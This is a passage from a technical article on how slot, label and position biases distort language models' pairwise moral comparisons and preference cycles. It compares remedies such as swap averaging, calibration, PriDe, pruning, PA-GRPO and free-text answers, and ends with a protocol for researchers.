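The averaged rankings also follow the content of the vignettes. Averaging the published human ratings over the six levels puts the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini agree with this order on 18 of 21 pairs, DeepSeek's on 17 and Grok's on 16. Random rankings would agree on about half. The models may therefore be responding to how severe each violation is rather than to the principle it breaks, as the researchers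 acknowledge. Either way, averaging seems to have revealed something the separate sets had in common.

A larger problem is that the researchers averaged over severity and order at the same time. A model could reasonably judge killing cats worse than defacing a courthouse, but hitting a hand with a ruler less bad than refusing to stand for a judge. These are different moral questions, so the average of the two verdicts describes neither. Changing the order of the options leaves the question the same, and a model has no moral reason to answer it differently.

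The researchers give a numerical example to show that averaging can also destroy a ranking. In the first set, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which fit the ranking x, y, z. In the second, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fit y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. The preferences reverse between the sets on two of the three pairs, which is plausible if the sets come from different vignettes. If they came from asking the same questions in two orders, the model would have to favour x over y in one order and y over x in the other, so the example would also contain slot bias.

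This happened with Llama 4. Its separate sets contained at most five cyclic triples, but its averaged probabilities contained 11. One likely reason is that opposite slot effects nearly cancelled, leaving averages so close to 0.5 that small differences could move them to either side of it. The theorem above does not rule this out, because it assumes a symmetric pull and covers only the averaging over order.

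Averaging of either kind makes the mixture model's test easier to pass. Wasson and colleagues point out that if several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture, their average must fit one too, but sets that don't fit may also have an average that does. Averaging can therefore hide a real cycle even when the slot pull is symmetric. Suppose the stances on x over y, y over z and z over x are all 1. Without slot bias, each choice has a probability of 0.73, and their sum of 2.19 exceeds the limit of 2. With a slot pull of 3, the averaged probabilities are only 0.55 each, and their sum of 1.65 is within the limit, so a mixture fits even though the cycle is still there. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 0.73 and reveal the cycle.

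Slot bias can also make a consistent ranking fail the mixture test. Suppose x, y and z have values of 0, 2 and 4, the first slot has a pull of 4, and x is listed before y and y before z. The probabilities are then 0.88 for x over y, 0.88 for y over z and 0.50 for z over x, which add up to 2.26, above the maximum of 2 for a mixture of rankings. Gemini's choices fit a mixture in none of its 12 sets before averaging, but did afterwards. Averaging may have removed a slot bias, or it may have weakened real inconsistencies enough for a mixture to fit.

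Mazeika and colleagues got better predictions when they averaged over order, which also suggests that averaging does more than create an artificial ranking. They tested the predictions on comparisons left out of the estimation, where an artificial ranking would have no obvious advantage. Part of the gain may be simple arithmetic, though, if averaging also removed slot effects from the choices to be predicted.

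A direct test would average the log-odds from the two orders within each severity level, then look for cycles in the resulting 30 sets. Cycles that disappeared would probably be due to slot bias, and those that remained would need another explanation. Wasson and colleagues report only the average over all 12 sets, but they published the probabilities needed for this test.

### Cycles that remain after both orders

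Outside morality, language models acting as judges provide good evidence that slot bias contributes to cycles but does not cause all of them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare three models' replies to the same instruction, showing every pair in both orders. After averaging the preferences over the two orders, they found that the three verdicts were not transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions for GPT-4-Turbo, depending on which three models were compared. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

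For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order of the replies changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, some cycles occurred even on instructions where all three verdicts were the same in both orders. A symmetric pull toward one slot cannot produce those cycles. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, which again suggests that position bias and cycles have partly separate causes.

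Xu and colleagues compared averaging both orders of each pair with using one random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, but slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's averages were often close to 0.5, so very small differences decided the winner. Averaging removes the effect of position from such a pair, but the judge still has no clear preference if it had none to begin with.

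Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that cycles come from combining several consistent rankings. If a model follows the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y a third of the time each, it chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 2/3. Averaging the rankings produces this cycle, which is the opposite of Wasson and colleagues' worry that averaging creates a ranking.

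The researchers asked seven open models which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using 50 descriptions based on the Moral Machine. One cycle came from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete. The researchers' standard was stricter than having no cycles. If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this standard more often than random noise around a single ranking could explain.

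Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each fixed prompt and presentation order to rule out order effects, and the violations remained. But fixing the order does not remove slot bias. In the example with values 0, 0.75 and 1.5, the cycle appears because the order is fixed. The main analysis is a better control because it combined both orders equally. If slot bias is constant, the combined probabilities depend only on the difference in value between two options, so they would also meet the stricter standard. The main analysis still found excess violations in nearly every combination of model and task.

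Label bias remains a possible cause of the cycles. The researchers labelled the options with random letters, but drew the two letters only once for each pair, before varying the prompt and the order. If each letter stayed with its item, a preference for K over R would help the same item in every trial of that pair. Across many pairs, the letters would favour items at random, like coin flips, which produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The paper's summary says the result holds after controlling for label bias, but its appendix mentions a separate test of labels only as something that could be done.

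Their explanation also seems to conflict with the finding that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets from Wasson and colleagues. The studies used different models and vignettes, but how they treated order may also matter. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, and slot bias can prevent a mixture from fitting in such a test. Chawla and colleagues combined the orders, which makes a fit easier.

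*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a related inconsistency that remained after the two orders were combined. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, ten times in each order. A consistent model should choose a version at least as often as any less desirable one. Depending on the model, only 10.1% to 80.1% of the seven-step sequences met this standard, although the models nearly always recognised the better version when comparing two versions directly.

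A symmetric slot pull of constant strength cannot cause these failures, because the averaged probability always rises with the stance. But many of the failures may not be cycles. A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 breaks the sequence, although the model still prefers both versions to the other statement. A cycle requires the better version to lose to a statement that the worse version beats. Ajayi and colleagues describe such reversals as their concern, but their main measure also counts much smaller drops, so it overstates how often the models' preferences form a cycle.

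## How can a study of moral choices remove both biases?

Telling a model to ignore the order of the options does not reliably help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them fairly, its RStd rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge. More promising remedies change the set of prompts, correct the probabilities, alter the model or remove the labels. Some need an answer key, which a study of moral choices does not have.

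### Averaging over arrangements

A swap average uses the two prompts that list A first, and a four-prompt average adds the two that list B first. If the label and position effects are additive, both averages equal the stance c, so the two extra prompts do not reduce the bias.

The extra prompts matter when the stance depends on which label is on top. The four-prompt average then relies less on one way of labelling the list, but half of it comes from prompts with an unusual list that may confuse the model.

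With first-token probabilities, each prompt takes one call, so averaging over four prompts takes twice as many calls as averaging over two. If the researcher has to sample answers anyway, using four prompts need not take more calls. Twenty answers per pair can be split into ten for each of two prompts or five for each of four, with about the same precision for the stance. However, if all five answers to a prompt are the same, the log-odds are infinite. It is safer to fit the equation to all pairs at once or to average the shares instead of the log-odds. Averaging the shares preserves the favoured option if the slot pull is the same in both orders.

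Single answers at temperature 0 need more care, because opposite answers cancel into a tie. With the four prompts numbered as before (A on top in 1 and 2, B on top in 3 and 4, x first in 1 and 3), the possible ties are:

| Choices in prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the model did |
|---|---|
| x, y, y, x | Answered "A" every time |
| y, x, x, y | Answered "B" every time |
| x, y, x, y | Chose the first line every time |
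| y, x, y, x | Chose the last line every time |
| x, x, y, y or y, y, x, x | Changed its choice with the order of the labels |

If the effects are additive, the last row cannot occur, and a three-to-one majority always agrees with the stance. The slot pull works in opposite directions in prompts 1 and 2, so it can overturn at most one of those two answers, and the same is true of prompts 3 and 4.

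Studies should report ties, the pairs in which a model's choice changes with the order of the options, as a separate result. Suppose a model chooses the option that expresses loyalty in both orders for 45 of 100 pairs, chooses the other option in both orders for 15, and ties on 40. Loyalty scores 75% if the ties are dropped and 65% if each counts as half. Readers can't tell from either score that the model chose by position in 40 of the pairs.

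### Estimating the bias once and subtracting it

Zhao and colleagues introduced *contextual calibration*, which measures a model's bias on a prompt without content. With "N/A" in place of a film review, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". The correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability on the "N/A" prompt. If a real review gets 58% for "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

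Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three empty inputs. This correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and required almost no extra computation.

For moral pairs, two empty prompts could separate the biases. One would list "A) N/A" above "B) N/A", and the other would list "B) N/A" first. The log-odds of answering "A" would be λ + π in the first prompt and λ − π in the second, so half their sum would give the label bias λ, and half their difference would give the position bias π. This works only if the model has the same biases when the options are empty as when they describe real wrongs.

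Subtracting the bias measured on empty options may not work for moral comparisons. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that "N/A" can introduce a bias of its own when a task compares two texts. When asked whether a sentence answers a question, a model may treat the "N/A" in the sentence as matching the "N/A" in the question and lean toward yes. Two empty options in a moral comparison are also identical, and when Buchanan and Foster offered Claude Haiku 4.5 identical portfolios, it gave its favoured slot 96%, a bias of about 3.2 in log-odds. If the bias on a real moral pair were only 1, subtracting 3.2 would create a bias of 2.2 in the opposite direction.

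PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, estimates the bias from real questions instead. It relies on their model of an answer as a prior multiplied by a preference for the content. For two options, this gives

- x beside A: P(A)/P(B) = (prior of A / prior of B) × (preference for x / preference for y)
- y beside A: P(A)/P(B) = (prior of A / prior of B) × (preference for y / preference for x)

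Multiplying the two lines cancels the preferences and leaves the square of the prior odds. If the observed odds are 1.65 and 0.74, their product is 1.22, and its square root gives prior odds of 1.1 to 1 in favour of A. With more than two options, PriDe averages the logarithm of each label's probability over the cyclic shifts of the contents, then exponentiates the averages and rescales them to sum to 1.

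PriDe needs fewer prompts than a full swap test because it does this for only a few questions. It averages their priors and divides the probabilities for every other question by that average. If the study estimates the prior from 5% of 1,000 moral pairs, it needs 100 prompts for those 50 pairs and 950 for the rest, a total of 1,050 instead of the 2,000 that a full swap test needs.

PriDe moves the contents of the options but keeps the labels in place, so its prior combines both biases and is valid only for lists with the same label order. In the example model, with λ = 0.6 and π = −0.5, the pull toward A is 0.1 in log-odds when A is on top, which gives the prior odds of 1.1. When B is on top, the pull toward A is 1.1 in log-odds. Prompt 3 has B on top and gives log-odds of −0.7 for x. Correcting them by 0.1 leaves −0.6, although the true stance is +0.4.

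In the original tests with 20 models from 2023 and earlier, PriDe reduced selection bias more than permuting the options in some of the questions, with the same small amount of computation. The priors hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the questions. They also transferred between exam subjects, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities were not available, so Zheng and colleagues had to approximate them with 100 sampled answers, which removes much of the saving in computation.

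Zheng, Yuan and colleagues reported more recent results in their paper on permutation-aware training, where they used PriDe as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of response pairs in which each model made the same choice in both orders, before and after the correction. The two Qwen3 models are from 2025.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 → 46.2 | 56.3 → 66.7 | 83.4 → 86.1 |
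| JudgeBench | 34.8 → 16.2 | 45.5 → 48.8 | 62.1 → 63.5 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 → 69.1 | 70.2 → 72.6 | 85.1 → 86.7 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 → 52.8 | 73.8 → 79.1 | 84.3 → 88.2 |

The correction helped in 11 of the 12 cases, but often only a little. The exception is hard to interpret because Llama's accuracy on JudgeBench was only 35% before the correction, which suggests many unusable answers. If the slot pull were the same for every pair and the answers did not vary at random, dividing by the right prior would raise consistency to 100%. But after the correction, Llama still changed its choice in more than half of the MT-Bench pairs. Its pull probably differs considerably between pairs, so a single prior leaves some bias in each. This bias would matter most in close moral comparisons.

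### Changing the model

A researcher with access to a model's weights can try to remove the source of the bias. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the model's last step, where a matrix turns an internal vector into a score for every token. They shuffled the options of 32 exam questions and compared the vectors that led to wrong answers with those that led to right answers to the same question. They used the average difference as a "bias vector" and set to zero the matrix rows that interacted most strongly with it, 32 rows in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and 128 in Bloomz 7B.

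Their second remedy needs no access to the model's weights. They added "I don't know" to the list of options, then took the most probable of the original options as the answer. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge in percent, with their measure of bias in brackets. This measure is zero when the model chooses each letter as often as that letter is correct.

| Model | Unchanged | Pruning | "I don't know" | Both |
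|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 (0.494) | 56.7 (0.302) | 60.7 (0.231) | 65.3 (0.124) |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9 (0.283) | 46.8 (0.191) | 48.9 (0.147) | 48.8 (0.088) |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 (0.040) | 67.2 (0.040) | 69.8 (0.019) | 69.5 (0.019) |

The extra option helped all three models, while pruning did nothing for Mistral, which had little bias to begin with.

Neither method carries over easily to moral comparisons. Pruning needs right and wrong answers to find the bias vector. A researcher could take the vector from exam questions, but the difference between right and wrong answers may also reflect how hard the questions were. The extra option turns a choice between two wrongs into a choice among three options, and Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio could shift the odds between the original two. A moral study that offers "I can't say" should count those answers rather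 than discard them.

Editing a model can also make it less consistent. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested UniBias, which switches off parts of the network that seem to carry the bias. Consistency on MT-Bench rose from 25.2% to 59.4% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 56.3% to 52.7% for Qwen3 8B.

Their own method, PA-GRPO, trains the model further. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts. If the model answers "A" every time, all answers to one prompt earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. PA-GRPO puts the answers to both orders in one group. An answer earns +1 for being correct and −1 for being wrong, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether the matching answer in the other order chose the same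 content. A model that always says "A" then earns 0 in one order and −2 in the other, while a model that picks the right content both times earns 2 in each. (Small adjustments for length and format are left out here.)

After this training, Llama 3.1 8B made the same choice in both orders for 85.5% of MT-Bench pairs without reasoning, up from 25.2%. With reasoning, it reached 88.0%, compared with 80.6% after ordinary GRPO. Qwen3 32B reached 91.6% with this training and 90.6% with ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement over the untrained models therefore did not depend on treating the two orders together.

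For pairs, the training used only the two prompts with A on top, so it could leave in place label and position biases that offset each other. Adding the two prompts with B on top would fix this but double the number of prompts.

More basically, training changes the preferences that a moral study is meant to measure. PA-GRPO rewards agreement with an answer key, which for response pairs came from human votes. Without a key, only the reward for consistency would remain, and a model could earn it by following any fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer text. This training is useful for making a model a more consistent judge, but it can't show what an existing model prefers.

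### Answers without labels

Scoring the text of each option avoids label bias but can favour common wording. A study can correct for this by taking the option's average log-probability per token after the question and subtracting its average after a neutral prompt.

Correcting for wording can change what a study concludes. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained copies of a small language model on web pages that individual people had visited, then tested whether each copy answered knowledge questions as its person did. Without the correction, training raised the match by 5 percentage points, but this improvement came from a preference for certain phrases. With the correction, the match fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

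In a moral comparison, both options still have to appear in the prompt, so position bias remains and the researcher needs to test both orders. The method also requires the probability of a text that the researcher supplies, and some providers don't give this because they return only the few most probable tokens.

Huang instead let the models answer in their own words. The prompt told a story and asked, for example, what single course of action the model would take, rather than asking for yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified the reply as choosing the greater good, choosing the moral rule, or making no clear commitment. Classifying models from two families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies.

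The transcriber also chooses between labelled options, so this method could move the bias from one model to the other. But the harm is likely to be small, because a reply such as "I would not give him the drug" leaves almost no doubt about the right category. If the log-odds of the right category are 8, a slot pull of 1 in either direction changes its probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas the same pull could change the choice in a close moral dilemma.

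Huang's tests support this expectation. He reversed the order of the transcriber's categories, replaced their names with balanced neutral labels, and repeated the classifications. None of these tests reversed a committed verdict. The two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed, and the families never gave opposite verdicts on the 22,471 replies that both counted as committed. Huang also checked difficult replies himself without seeing the transcribers' classifications, and the direction of the verdicts was similarly stable.

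The remaining risk comes from replies that hedge, because the transcriber then has to make a close decision itself. Such replies made up only 1% to 2% of Huang's sample, but another set of dilemmas might produce more. Both families could also misread a reply in the same way, and one came from the same company as several of the tested models.

Free text does not remove position bias from the first model's answer. Huang's stories always described the events in the same order, so the results cannot show whether the models favoured the course mentioned first. The free-text verdicts correlated with the models' ratings (a median of 0.87 across configurations) and equally well with the balanced yes/no answers, but these correlations would be just as high if every free-text verdict shifted equally toward one side.

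To use this method for the question "Which is worse?", a researcher should show each pair of acts in both orders and ask the model to name the worse act. If the model isn't asked to name the act, it may answer "the first one", which reintroduces a label.

### A protocol for pairwise comparisons

The table compares the remedies for a study of 1,000 pairs. It assumes that one call per prompt is enough.

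| Remedy | Calls | Effect on the biases | What it assumes or needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap average | 2,000 | Cancels both | An equal slot pull in both orders |
| Four-prompt average | 4,000 | Cancels and separates both | Effects that add up |
| Two empty prompts | 1,002 | Subtracts both | The same biases on empty options |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1,050 | Subtracts their sum | The same slot pull on every pair |
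| "I don't know" option | 1,000 | Reduced their joint effect on exams | An extra option that leaves the preference unchanged |
| Node pruning | 1,000, plus the pruning | Reduced their joint effect in two of three models | Weights and an answer key |
| PA-GRPO | 1,000, plus the training | Reduces their sum | Weights, an answer key and a changed model |
| Free text in both orders | 2,000, plus 2,000 to transcribe | Avoids label bias in the answer and cancels position bias | Replies that state a clear choice |

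Averaging is the best default for a study of moral choices. It needs no answer key, leaves the model unchanged and allows the pull toward a slot to differ from pair to pair.

Comparing seven wrongs in pairs gives 21 pairs, which take 42 prompts for a swap test and 84 for the full crossing. The swap test saves only 42 prompts, so the full crossing is worth running. In a study of 1,000 pairs, the researcher could run the full crossing on 50 pairs and only the swap test on the rest, which takes 2,100 prompts instead of 4,000.

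A pilot should use all four prompts and at least two sets of labels, such as A/B and 1/2. With two sets, 21 pairs require 168 prompts. The pilot should include pairs that the researcher expects to be close, since a bias may not show in clear ones. The results show how often the model gives a usable answer in each arrangement and whether the stance changes when the second label is on top. If unusable answers are common in only one arrangement, the average over the remaining answers is no longer balanced, and the researcher should change the format before the main study.

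In the main study, every prompt should start a new conversation. The researcher should send the four arrangements in random order over the same period, so that an update to a hosted model isn't mistaken for a label effect. Randomising which wrong counts as x in each pair also helps. If the same wrong were always x, any bias left after averaging would favour it every time.

Extra calls are more useful for testing new wordings than for repeating the same prompts. In Huang's moral ratings, random variation between repeats accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variance across equivalent forms of a question, and the form accounted for the rest. For 21 pairs, running the full crossing in three wordings takes 252 calls, the same number as running it three times in one wording.

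The analysis should average log-odds within each pair and keep pairs of different severity apart. Only then should the researcher look for cycles. The report should include:

- the stance on every pair, with the results for each label order;
- the average label and position biases, with their signs;
- ties and unusable answers, counted separately for each arrangement;
- the exact prompts, model version, dates and reasoning setting;
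- the raw probabilities or answers, so that others can average them differently.

Intervals should also reflect the number of wrongs, not just the number of prompts. Each of the seven wrongs appears in six pairs, so one oddly worded description can affect all six.

The swap test is enough if a researcher wants to know which option a model favours in the ordinary format and makes no claim about the cause of any bias. It is also enough for the main part of a larger study if the pilot finds nearly the same stances with either label on top. The full crossing is necessary for any claim about label bias or position bias, and for results that should hold when the labels appear in another order. Studies that use yes/no questions need Huang's eight prompts per dilemma to separate the verdict as well.

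If only single answers at temperature 0 are available, the study can start with the swap test and add the two prompts with B on top only for pairs that end in a tie. With eight ties among 21 pairs, this takes 42 + 16 = 58 prompts. The extra answers show whether the model was following a label or a position on those pairs, but not how common either bias is in the whole set, because they cover only pairs on which the model was inconsistent.
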